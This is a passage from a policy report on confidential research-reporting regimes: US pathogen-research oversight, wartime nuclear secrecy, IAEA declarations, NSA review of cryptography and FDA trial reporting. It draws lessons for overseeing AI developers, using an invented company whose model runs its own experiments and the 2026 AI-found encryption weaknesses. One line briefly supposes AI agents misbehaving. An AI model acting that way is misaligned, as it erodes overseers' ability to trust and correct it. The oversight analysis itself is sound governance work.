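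One of the six, Michael Osterholm, wrote to NIH that the meeting had been "one-sided". He complained that the board had heard how useful the mutations would be for monitoring wild viruses, but that nobody had briefed it on whether existing monitoring could use them. Kawaoka told Scientific American, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that the board reversed itself because the scientists had managed to explain how few changes separated the wild virus from an airborne one. Both accounts could be right. Because the evidence changed and the only compromise fell through in the same few months, the second vote doesn't prove that the first was mistaken.

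The health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, accepted the board's advice on April 20. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government gave him an export licence.

The US government had paid for both projects. H5N1 was also on its list of tightly controlled pathogens, so federal inspectors had periodically visited the laboratories and reviewed their security. But no rule had required anyone to ask what an attacker could learn from the results before the papers were ready to print. The board concluded that officials needed to raise such questions early in the research.

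### Rules for catching the research earlier

The government issued its first policy on the day the board's March meeting began. It covered "dual-use research of concern", meaning research whose results others could directly misapply to threaten public health, farming or the environment. Federal agencies had to search their current and proposed projects for work that used any of 15 listed germs and toxins and might produce any of seven effects, such as making a germ spread more easily. If a project also met the general definition, the agency and the researchers agreed on a plan to reduce the risk. The agency could ask the researchers to hold back details, classify the work or refuse to pay for it. Agencies reported their totals to the White House but did not have to publish a list of the projects.

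A second policy, from September 2014, brought universities and other research institutions into the process. A scientist working with one of the 15 agents had to tell a committee at their institution, which decided whether the project was of concern. If it was, the institution had 30 days to notify the funding agency and 90 days to send it a draft plan for managing the risk. The committee reviewed the plan every year. Institutions that took federal money for life science had to do the same for their privately funded work on those agents. Again, the public had no right to a list of the projects.

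Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that neither policy treated a possible pandemic as worse than other dangers. Accidents in 2014 made that harder to defend. Federal laboratories had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. In October, the White House stopped funding experiments that might make flu or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more harmful or easier to spread. Francis Collins, who then ran NIH, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had allowed ten of them to resume.

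The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, lifted its pause in December 2017 with a new process known as P3CO. It dropped the list of germs. The trigger was now the thing that the experiment would create, an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". This meant a germ that scientists had made more transmissible or more virulent, and that was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. The process had four steps:

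1. A scientist applied for a grant in the usual way.
2. If staff at the funding agency expected the work to create or use such a germ, they sent the application up to the department.
3. A departmental committee judged it against eight criteria. Among other things, there had to be no safer way to answer the question, and the germ had to be a believable source of a future pandemic.
4. If the committee said no, the agency could not fund the work. If it said yes, the agency could still refuse.

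All of this happened before the experiment began, which was a large improvement on 2011. But the committee's members and reasoning stayed secret, and the public got only short notes on the outcomes.

In May 2024, the Biden administration issued a single policy to replace all of these. Scientists would check their own proposals, committees at their institutions would check them again, and the projects that might create pandemic germs would go to the department. COGR, an association of research universities, said that the policy "vastly expands" the number of germs and experiments that need review. Epstein had the opposite worry. The policy no longer required that a germ be a believable pandemic threat, and he thought this left room for scientists to build a pandemic virus that would never have existed otherwise. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety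 and Biosecurity*, the policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump ordered officials to replace it.

### Four reviews in seven years

Epstein reports that the department reviewed four projects in all under P3CO. It reviewed two in 2018 and approved both after changes meant to lower the risks and raise the benefits. In 2019 it reviewed a third and allowed funding only for the parts that didn't involve enhanced pandemic germs. In 2024 it turned down the fourth.

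So the committee did scrutinise the projects it received, but it received so few that even the people who had helped design the policy were surprised. When Gillum and colleagues surveyed biosafety professionals, 63 of the 361 who answered the question said their institutions did research that might create such germs. Several of the 63 may have worked at the same place, but Epstein still reckons that they represented many tens of institutions. He concludes that either biosafety professionals misunderstood the definition or most of the relevant research never reached the committee. Both possibilities would be a problem, because the system relied on people to recognise the work that needed review.

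Journals and charities had found just as little. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, collected their figures:

| Who was looking | What they looked at | Flagged for security | Rejected for security |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals | A sample of 16,000 papers submitted after 2003 | 3 | Not given |
| Nature Publishing Group | 74,000 biology papers, 2005–2008 | 28 | 0 |
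| Wellcome Trust | Grant applications up to the end of 2006 | 3 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust | Grant applications, 2009 to early 2014 | 2 | 0 |

Rappert thinks reviewers missed a good deal of dangerous research because of how they searched, though it is also possible that very little biology is dangerous. Reviewers looked at one paper or grant at a time, and each seemed to add little to what was already known, even when the line of research as a whole was leading to something dangerous. Many scientists had never thought about how others might misuse their work. Those who had lacked an agreed way to weigh a vague future attack against the promise of better medicine, and most people assumed that the research would bring benefits. Few organisations published the results of their reviews, so nobody could learn much from them.

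The low counts also leave out scientists who changed their work voluntarily. In a 2007 survey that Rappert cites, nearly one in six American life scientists said that worries about bioterrorism had led them to change what they studied, whom they worked with or what they published. Only 16% of those asked completed it, and worried scientists may have been more likely to reply, so the true share could be much smaller. In 2013, a group that had found what looked like a new botulinum toxin consulted several federal agencies and then published without the genetic sequence because no treatment existed, although no formal review had required this.

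The best-known failure of reporting concerns NIH's grant for coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH had decided that neither the 2014 pause nor P3CO applied to the work, but it required the researchers to stop and tell NIH if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. This rule was sensible because it used a measurable threshold instead of an opinion, but such a rule achieves little if nobody follows up on missing reports. In January 2023, the health department's inspector general found that the group holding the grant had filed a progress report almost two years late, and that NIH had not dealt with the problem in time. NIH has said that the viruses in the project were too different from the one behind COVID-19 to have caused the pandemic.

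The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised P3CO itself in the same month. It objected that the department had never said how likely a dangerous result had to be before staff should "reasonably anticipate" it and refer the project. Two months later, NSABB recommended a wider definition and an end to the automatic exemptions for vaccine development and for monitoring wild viruses. *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens*, an article by biosecurity scholars, had also found "substantial gaps" in the policies. There is no evidence to settle whether the rules prevented an accident or an attack, because dangerous accidents are rare and nobody knows what the refused experiment would have produced.

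### The dispute over closed reviews

The first two projects approved under P3CO were new work by Kawaoka and Fouchier. The public learned of the approvals only in February 2019, when *Science* reported them. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, protested in the *Washington Post* that the government had not named the reviewers or explained its reasons. They thought the public was entitled to know why officials had accepted the risk, because an escaped flu virus could kill people anywhere in the world.

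The department replied that grant applications contain unpublished ideas and proprietary information that rivals could exploit, and that reviewers criticise proposals more frankly in private. Security was also a concern, and in January 2020 the government asked NSABB how to balance it against openness. The government then suspended the task so that the board's members could work on COVID-19.

These are good reasons for keeping the applications and the discussion private, but weak reasons for hiding who the reviewers were or how they applied the criteria. NIH publishes the names of the scientists on its ordinary grant panels while keeping their individual critiques confidential, and panel members still criticise each other's work. The department could have briefly explained why no safer experiment would do, or what changes the committee had demanded, without publishing instructions for the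 experiment. The Government Accountability Office largely agreed, and told the department to publish whatever wasn't sensitive about the reviewers' expertise and their use of the criteria. Naming reviewers could expose them to threats, which many virologists received during the pandemic, but the department could have published the reasoning without the names.

Secrecy also made it hard to defend the decisions. The review had changed both approved projects, and saying so publicly would have been the best answer to the critics. In 2012, outsiders learned of Osterholm's complaint only because somebody leaked his letter.

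Institutions must report serious laboratory accidents to NIH within 30 days, and some exposures to dangerous germs immediately, and anyone can obtain the reports through the Freedom of Information Act, according to NIH (2026). In 2020, ProPublica used such records to describe six incidents with laboratory-made coronaviruses at the University of North Carolina. Scientists disliked the publicity, but the reporting system remained in place.

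### The 2025 order and the rules in force

Trump's May 2025 order suspended federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly meaning work that makes a germ more harmful, until a new policy was ready. It also barred federal funding for such research in countries of concern, including China. Officials had 120 days to write it, but Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without a new policy.

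In the meantime, NIH staff had to identify the projects that might fall under the order. They drew up a list, then removed the projects they judged not to be dangerous. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, overruled them and ordered them to submit the full list, according to an NIH statement that OncoDaily reposted. The staff knew the science best, but they worked for the institute that had funded it, so either side could accuse the other of bias.

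The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), released on July 20, replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It bans federal funding for any experiment likely to produce one of seven effects, such as making a germ deadlier or resistant to drugs, if this could cause serious harm to society. It applies to every germ, whereas the 2012 policy covered only those on a list.

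Before applying for funding, a scientist must state in writing whether the project is dangerous or could become so, and an official at the institution certifies the answer under penalty of law. If the project may be dangerous, a committee of at least five experts at the institution analyses the risk. A single national board then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. If a project unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the scientist must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. Every year, institutions that take federal money must also report any privately funded work of this kind, and agencies treat what they learn as proprietary business information. Anyone who hides such work risks losing federal life-science funding for up to five years.

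The critics of P3CO got part of what they argued for. The board must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish a yearly report on its recommendations. Trump's order had gone further and called for a public source of information on the projects themselves. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's summary, says that a "public-facing" board will help restore trust in this research.

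None of this is in operation yet. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that projects NIH has flagged stay on hold until agencies publish their detailed guidance and the board exists. The board was due by October 18 and the guidance by November 17, but neither seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so in practice the policy still means a pause. Institutions have until mid-January to set up their committees.

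Scientists' first reactions were mixed. Even some who want tighter rules fear that the vague wording will make it less clear what the government will fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology said the government should invest in safe laboratories instead of banning research that could help detect and treat disease. Like the policies before it, this one could end under the next president. The U.S. Congress' *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which a Senate committee approved last year, would establish a review board by law.

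The policy barely covers AI. The ban doesn't apply to a scientist who uses a model to design a new germ on a computer, unless the work involves a country or organisation of concern. Otherwise, the rules start to apply when somebody proposes to make the germ. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that a group of agencies will only monitor such uses of AI.

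### What AI reporting can copy

The biology rules are enforced through grants. A university that breaks them can lose the money that keeps its laboratories open, but Alder, the invented AI company, gets its money from investors and customers. The president can't close that gap alone. According to a footnote in the 2026 policy, stopping dangerous work at every American institution would take a new statute. A lasting duty on AI developers would also need a statute. California and New York have passed statutes, so they can already regulate companies that take no public money.

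Biologists also have to describe an experiment before they get funding for it, which gives officials an obvious moment to ask questions. Alder's model picks and runs experiments all day, and nobody writes proposals for them. The nearest equivalent to a proposal is a planned training run, which the Commerce Department's abandoned rule would have required companies to report in advance. For everything else, officials need regular filings, plus a quick notice when something surprising happens. Biology's 24-hour rule is a useful model for that notice, but it will be harder to follow in AI because Alder may not know which of several hundred changes made its model more capable, whereas a virologist who sees a virus spreading too well knows which experiment to stop.

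The old list of 15 agents, like the threshold of 10^26 operations in the state AI laws, is easy to check but misses anything dangerous that falls outside it. Biology moved to a definition based on effects, which covers more but leaves people arguing about what it means. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, a senior NIH official, denied it. Epstein thinks they meant different things by the phrase. An AI law can avoid some of these disputes by using a simple test, such as spending, to determine which companies must report.

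Biology's most useful lesson for AI is that reporting should not depend on someone first judging the work to be dangerous. A file on a dangerous experiment usually began only when a scientist or grant officer decided that it was dangerous, so a project that nobody flagged looked the same as a safe one. A scientist who spoke up also risked losing the project. California's quarterly summaries have the same weakness, because they depend on which risks a company has chosen to assess. If Alder instead has to report every quarter what share of its experiments AI chose, whatever the answer, its staff never have to call their own work dangerous. The 2026 biology policy also lets its board audit up to a quarter of the answers in which scientists said they had nothing to report, a check that would suit AI just as well.

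NIH was in an awkward position because it was judging research it had chosen to fund. The Commerce Department doesn't fund Alder's research, but it promotes American technology abroad, and the Pentagon buys AI models. The people who review Alder's reports should answer to neither department. Their names and the reasons for their decisions could be public even if the reports stay confidential.

Finally, rules for sharing secret information need to be in place before anyone has to share it. In 2011, the board wanted a middle course between publishing everything and withholding it, but this failed because there was no lawful way to send the details to the foreign scientists who needed them. A regulator could have the same problem with Alder. If a confidential report showed that the June model could break into hospital systems, officials might want to warn British testers or a German software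 company within days, but the details might again fall under export controls. A reporting law should therefore specify who may receive such warnings and exempt them from those controls.

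## What happened when nuclear and cryptography research was reported or kept secret?

The experts who reviewed the bird flu papers in 2011 were judging finished experiments. Nuclear physicists had to decide whether to publish in 1939, before anyone knew whether an atomic bomb was possible, and they kept results secret without any government asking them to. Their secrecy, and later American attempts to control nuclear physics and cryptography, delayed other people by between a few weeks and about sixteen years. The nearest existing duty to report research progress is an international agreement under which more than 140 countries tell inspectors what nuclear research is going on and where, without explaining how it works.

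### The physicists' silence

In January 1939, the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that uranium atoms can split, a process that physicists soon named fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that if each splitting atom released extra neutrons, those neutrons could split more atoms and start an explosive chain reaction. He asked colleagues in America, Britain and France to keep any such result secret.

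Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused Szilard's request to withhold its results. It published evidence of the extra neutrons in March and an estimate of their number in April. American teams had asked a journal to hold back their papers, but now they let them appear. One laboratory's refusal had ended Szilard's first attempt at secrecy after a few weeks. Two days after the April paper came out, the chemist Paul Harteck and a colleague wrote to the German military that nuclear physics might produce an explosive far more powerful than any existing one.

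The war made scientists more willing to keep research secret. In June 1940, the *Physical Review* reported the discovery of element 93, a step towards plutonium, and British physicists protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was by then organising a committee to vet papers on fission. Journal editors sent him papers they were unsure about, and he told them whether to publish after the committee had reviewed them. No law required this. Henry Smyth, who wrote the US government's official account in 1945, judged the arrangement very successful, but added that the committee soon had almost no papers to review because most American physicists had gone into war work.

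The physicists hid at least two important results. In May 1940, Louis Turner of Princeton worked out that the common form of uranium could be turned into a new element that might also release atomic energy, and he held back his paper until 1946. Enrico Fermi's group withheld its finding that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite in early 1941 and found that it absorbed too many, probably because his sample was impure. The German project relied instead on heavy water from Norway, and Allied saboteurs and bombers disrupted the supply. Historians disagree about how much secrecy contributed to Germany's choice of heavy water, since some German officials knew about the impurities and thought pure graphite would cost too much. Publishing Fermi's figures would still have made graphite harder to dismiss.

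The lack of publications also alerted a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, to the American work. In 1940 he had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without any outside neutron. In early 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant, he went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to the discovery. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin in April to say so.

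Flerov's letter probably wasn't decisive. Soviet spies in Britain had sent Moscow far more detailed information the previous autumn, and Stalin approved only a small project that September. But Flerov had worked out the main fact by reading journals.

AI developers could also reveal a secret advance by ceasing to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic both published training-loss curves in late 2026, and if either company stopped, its rivals would wonder why. Requiring developers to report every quarter, whatever the result, reveals less than requiring them to start reporting when something important happens, because outsiders see the same routine whether or not there has been an advance.

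The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 revealed the most important part of the secret to every government, which was that a bomb would work. Six days later, the United States published Smyth's account, which described the general methods but left out most of the engineering.

### Knowledge that is secret from birth

Congress replaced the voluntary system with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created "restricted data", which covers information about designing or making atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. Most government information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but restricted data is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it until officials release it. The government reads the Act as covering even the ideas of a private scientist who has never seen a government document. Someone who passes on restricted data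 with the intent to harm the United States can go to prison for life.

The Act came too late to stop the worst leak. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime bomb project, had given Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. The Act may have done more to slow countries with fewer spies and physicists, but nobody can say by how many years.

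The drawbacks of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 are easier to see than its benefits. British scientists had helped build the bomb, but the Act cut off their government from American nuclear research. Britain spent years developing its own bomb and tested it in 1952. American companies could do little work on nuclear power until Congress loosened the rules in 1954.

An unusual test of the law came in 1979, when a small magazine, *The Progressive*, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews, without access to classified documents. The government argued that the design was restricted data anyway, and a federal judge temporarily banned publication. Six months later a newspaper printed a letter by another amateur who had worked out much the same design, so the government dropped the case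 and the article appeared. No higher court has decided whether the government may treat a private person's own ideas as secret as soon as they exist.

Officials still use their power to classify, though rarely on private research. In 2001, the U.S. Energy Department classified parts of an Australian company's method for enriching uranium with lasers.

A similar law for AI would be much harder to comply with. Few people need to know how to build a hydrogen bomb, but thousands of engineers use the methods that make AI research faster, and they change employers often. If Alder's method for letting a model choose experiments became secret from birth, every competitor that came up with the same idea would unknowingly break the law.

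### Declaring research to the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons, requires countries to declare that their nuclear research exists but lets them keep their methods secret.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors checked the nuclear material that Iraq declared but missed a large secret enrichment programme elsewhere in the country. Enrichment raises the share of the kind of uranium that bombs and most reactors need. A country can learn a great deal about it without using any uranium, for example by building and spinning empty centrifuges, so inspectors who only counted material would miss the early stages. In 1997, in response to this failure, the IAEA's governing board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that extends reporting to research.

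| What the country declares | What it says | How strict the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material and that the government funds, authorises, controls or commissions | General description and location | Must declare |
| Private research that uses no nuclear material, if it concerns enrichment, recovering plutonium from used fuel, or processing certain dangerous wastes | General description and location | Must make "every reasonable effort" |
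| Approved plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years, including planned research | General plans | Must declare |

The first declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol taking effect, and updates are due every May. A country with nothing new to report has to say so. The protocol covers the development of processes and equipment for making fuel, running reactors, and handling spent fuel and waste. It exempts theoretical research, basic science, and medical and agricultural uses.

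The agency doesn't routinely inspect everything on the list. Its analysts compare the declarations with scientific papers, satellite images, trade information and earlier filings, and ask the government about anything that doesn't match. If the answers don't settle the matter, inspectors can ask to visit, usually with 24 hours' notice. At a research site they can look around, examine production and shipping records, and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. If a government can't get them into a private laboratory, it has to try to satisfy them in some other way.

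The host country can cover equipment or restrict parts of a visit to protect commercial secrets and details that would help someone build a bomb, as long as the inspectors can still establish that nobody is hiding nuclear work. The protocol also requires the agency to protect what it learns with strict secrecy rules, including confidentiality terms for its staff and procedures for handling leaks. The governing board approves these rules and reviews them periodically.

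The protocol had an early success in South Korea, where it took effect in February 2004. While preparing its first declaration that summer, the government disclosed that scientists at a state institute had used lasers to enrich a fifth of a gram of uranium in 2000, some of it close to weapons grade. South Korea should already have reported the experiment under its older agreement, because the work used nuclear material, but it did so only when it had to answer the protocol's new questions about research.

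The protocol also covers American companies. Since 2009, those doing covered civilian research have had to file reports with the Commerce Department, even if they take no government money. The department's export-control bureau, which took Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026, runs the system. A federal statute exempts the filings from public records requests, and the United States can leave out anything it considers important to national security. The federal government therefore already requires some private companies to report unpublished research in confidence, so requiring AI developers to do the same would be less novel than opponents suggest.

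The protocol has two weaknesses as a model for AI reporting. Inspectors can learn from a "general description" that a laboratory is working on laser enrichment, but not whether the lasers work yet. The EU's Code of Practice has the same gap in its questions about how companies use their models. Nuclear inspectors can also check physical evidence, because uranium leaves traces that are very hard to clean up. AI research leaves mostly computer logs, which the company keeps.

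Countries can also withdraw. Iran had been following the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol without ratifying it, but stopped in February 2021, and the agency could no longer monitor much of the country's centrifuge production. This problem would be smaller in domestic law, since a company can't withdraw from a statute.

### Cryptographers and the NSA

Until the 1970s, the NSA had little competition in cryptography, the mathematics of codes. Banks then needed encryption for electronic payments, and IBM designed a cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard.

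In 1974, IBM's designers found a powerful general method of attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened their cipher against it and, after talks with the NSA, kept the method secret. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered and published it in 1990. In 1994, the IBM designer Don Coppersmith confirmed that his team had already known about it, and explained that publishing it would have weakened America's advantage over other countries.

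That secret lasted about sixteen years, longer than most. In the meantime, designers who had never heard of the attack built ciphers that it could break, including FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987. The NSA had helped to strengthen certain parts of IBM's design, but because IBM couldn't explain why it had chosen them, many outsiders suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness in them. The NSA had also pressed for a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by brute force.

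In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. In 1977, three researchers at MIT developed RSA, a system that still protects much of the internet. British government mathematicians had found the same ideas a few years earlier and kept them secret until 1997. The secrecy gained Britain very little, because the American researchers discovered the ideas independently within a few years.

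In July 1977, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was sponsoring a conference that autumn. He warned that presenting cryptography papers to foreigners might break arms export law. The NSA said he had written on his own initiative. MIT stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper until its lawyers were satisfied. At the conference, Hellman read his students' papers himself, because Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student.

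Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, wanted legal power to review such papers. He didn't get it, but the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a group of academics, lawyers and officials to look for a compromise. In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial:

1. An author would send a paper to the NSA before publishing it.
2. The NSA would reply quickly and explain any objection as far as secrecy allowed.
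3. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser from a list supplied by the National Academy of Sciences.
4. The author could publish whatever the outcome.

George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented. He thought the review would damage research and that the NSA hadn't shown any need for it.

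Accounts of the scheme suggest that researchers sent the NSA a few hundred papers at most during the 1980s, and that it asked for changes in only a handful. This may be because few academic papers threatened national security, or because researchers did not submit the most sensitive ones. When the NSA did object to a paper, it also revealed to the author that the idea was important.

As far as the public record shows, nobody formally abolished the scheme. Researchers drifted away from it as the field grew, developing its own conferences and gaining many members outside the United States who had no reason to take part. By 1989, the NSA had little control over publication. It persuaded Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle, but a programmer, John Gilmore, got a copy and posted it online. The government spent the next decade trying to restrict exports of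 encryption software, then dropped most of those controls in 2000.

The scheme somewhat reduced the conflict between academics and the NSA. Academics could publish, and the NSA saw some of their work early. But it is a poor model for AI companies, because professors wanted to publish and would have done so within months anyway. Alder may never publish its methods, so a review that starts with a draft paper would miss most of what Alder learns.

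### Secrecy orders on inventions

The government has much firmer power over inventors. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the office forbids the inventor to disclose the idea and withholds the patent. An inventor who breaks the order can be imprisoned for up to two years. Each order lasts a year, but officials can keep renewing it. The inventor can claim compensation.

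At the end of fiscal year 2022, 6,057 patent secrecy orders were in force, according to patent office figures that the Federation of American Scientists obtained. The total was 5,135 in 2010. Many orders cover work that the government paid for, but an order can also bar an inventor who never took public money from disclosing an invention. In 1978, officials imposed orders on George Davida's cipher device and on a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai, a Seattle inventor. Both men went to the press, and officials lifted both orders within about six months.

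The best evidence on the effects of secrecy orders comes from the Second World War, when the patent office issued more than 11,000 of them. The economist Daniel Gross found that the orders kept the inventions out of public view, but also reduced later inventions that built on them and made it harder for companies to sell products. Most of these orders ended soon after the war, but today's orders aren't tied to an event that would end them.

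Under the Act, the government does not see AI research that a company keeps as a trade secret, because the process begins with a patent application. Alder could avoid the process by not applying for a patent.

### The discoveries of November and December 2026

AI has since brought back secrecy about cryptography. In late 2026, AI companies published one set of discoveries after expert review and withheld another, which they and the government have kept secret.

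Anthropic published the first set of results, which an unreleased version of Claude had found. They concerned lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Lattice problems underlie new "post-quantum" encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Shao (2026) reported in *Days after Anthropic's cryptography breakthrough* that Anthropic showed the results on November 16 to several researchers who later joined the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 specialists. The company also told the US government, then published four papers on November 30.

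One paper described a new quantum attack, and the others supported the security of lattice systems. A member of the panel told Shao that using the attack would take "a computer much larger than the observable universe". The panel's review resembled the one academics tried in 1981, except that independent cryptographers did the judging. Anthropic waited two weeks, and outsiders can now check the mathematics. But the delay also gave rumours time to spread, including false claims that RSA had been broken (Martin, 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

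Two days later, on December 2, the NSA and two other federal agencies announced the other set, saying that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noted that the NSA told those operators to remove several widely used methods but did not say that anyone had broken them.

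It was unclear whether the two sets were related until the next day, when Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists that the unpublished discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He wouldn't name the algorithms, but he expected the threat to remain a matter for national security agencies and not for criminals. NIST (2026), the US agency that sets civilian encryption standards, said the same day that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

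Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on December 5 that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

The case for withholding the methods is strong because nobody can repair the mathematics. The only defence is to replace the encryption, which takes years in large organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Someone with the published method could start attacking much sooner.

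The timing and vagueness of the warning are harder to defend. The companies and the government had been in talks since the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The NSA itself warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, so anyone who needs to keep medical or diplomatic records secret for decades would have wanted to hear in the summer. The vague announcement also caused alarm. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. The security expert Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this fear could push organisations into rushed upgrades that break important systems. He wants officials to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly.

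The government may also have done more than receive reports. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The sources said the agency was considering security clearances for such work and a "first look" at any significant finding. The NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, December 8, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman has said the government is right to decide who sees such work and when.

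A pause may not gain much time. One source told Reuters that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. IBM and the NSA were able to keep an attack secret for sixteen years because very few people could have found it. Two companies have now separately found weaknesses within months, and a third laboratory could do the same without telling anyone.

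That is the best argument for a duty to report such findings. Anthropic and OpenAI came forward voluntarily, but the public cannot know whether another developer has found the same thing and stayed quiet. The choice of recipient also matters, because the NSA both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones. If it learns of a weakness first, it has a reason to fix it but may also want to keep it for its own use. A reporting law could require that the same finding go to NIST on the same day, so that an agency with no interest in using the weakness also knows about it.

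## Do regulators act on confidential reports and keep them safe?

Telling NIST about a weakness in encryption helps only if its staff understand the report, act on it and keep it secure. Drug companies, banks and pilots have reported to US agencies in confidence for decades. The agencies usually received the important facts but often acted on them too late. Hackers have also broken into at least two systems where agencies kept such reports.

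### Unapproved drugs

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an application with its animal results, manufacturing methods and a detailed plan for the trial. The trial can begin 30 days later unless the FDA puts it on hold. Larissa Lapteva and Anne Pariser studied about 1,400 applications from 2013 and found that the FDA had put roughly 9% on hold.

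The company must keep reporting during the trial. If a patient dies or nearly dies from an unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, the company has seven days to tell the FDA. For other serious, unexpected reactions, it has 15 days. Every year it sends a summary of deaths, side effects and results so far, along with its plans for the coming year. The FDA normally won't confirm that an application exists unless the company has already made that public.

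The public gets a separate, much less detailed record. Companies must list most trials beyond the earliest stage on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. The entry gives the drug, the disease, the number of patients and what the trial will measure, so a rival learns what the company is testing but not how to make it. A 2007 law also requires companies to post the results of many trials, usually within a year of collecting the main data, though they can delay this while a drug awaits approval.

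The public record matters even when a regulator has the full results. When the FDA decided which antidepressants to approve, it had the full trial results, but the doctors who prescribed the drugs did not. In a 2008 paper, Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer of psychiatric drugs, and his colleagues compared the FDA's records on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what was published in journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA's figure was 51%.

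The website hasn't fully solved this. A 2020 paper by Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found that only 41% of 4,209 trials with overdue or posted results had met the deadline, and the government had not fined anybody.

The FDA can also receive too many reports. Its cancer office got nearly 18,000 urgent safety reports a year between 2006 and 2014, and when staff reviewed a sample of 160, they found only 22 useful. Companies send so many because sending a pointless report is safer for them than leaving one out. Officials who read reports one at a time can also miss a pattern. In 1993, five of the 15 patients in an NIH trial of fialuridine, a hepatitis drug, died. An FDA task force then looked back at earlier trials and found deaths that doctors had individually attributed to other causes. If Alder sent a separate notice each time an agent misbehaved, officials could similarly miss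 a rising rate that a quarterly figure would reveal.

### What examiners knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Bank examiners see more than the FDA does, because they read a bank's internal records and question its managers throughout the year. They rate the bank and write up serious weaknesses as "findings" that it has to fix. The public sees neither the ratings nor the findings, and a bank that publishes its own rating breaks federal rules.

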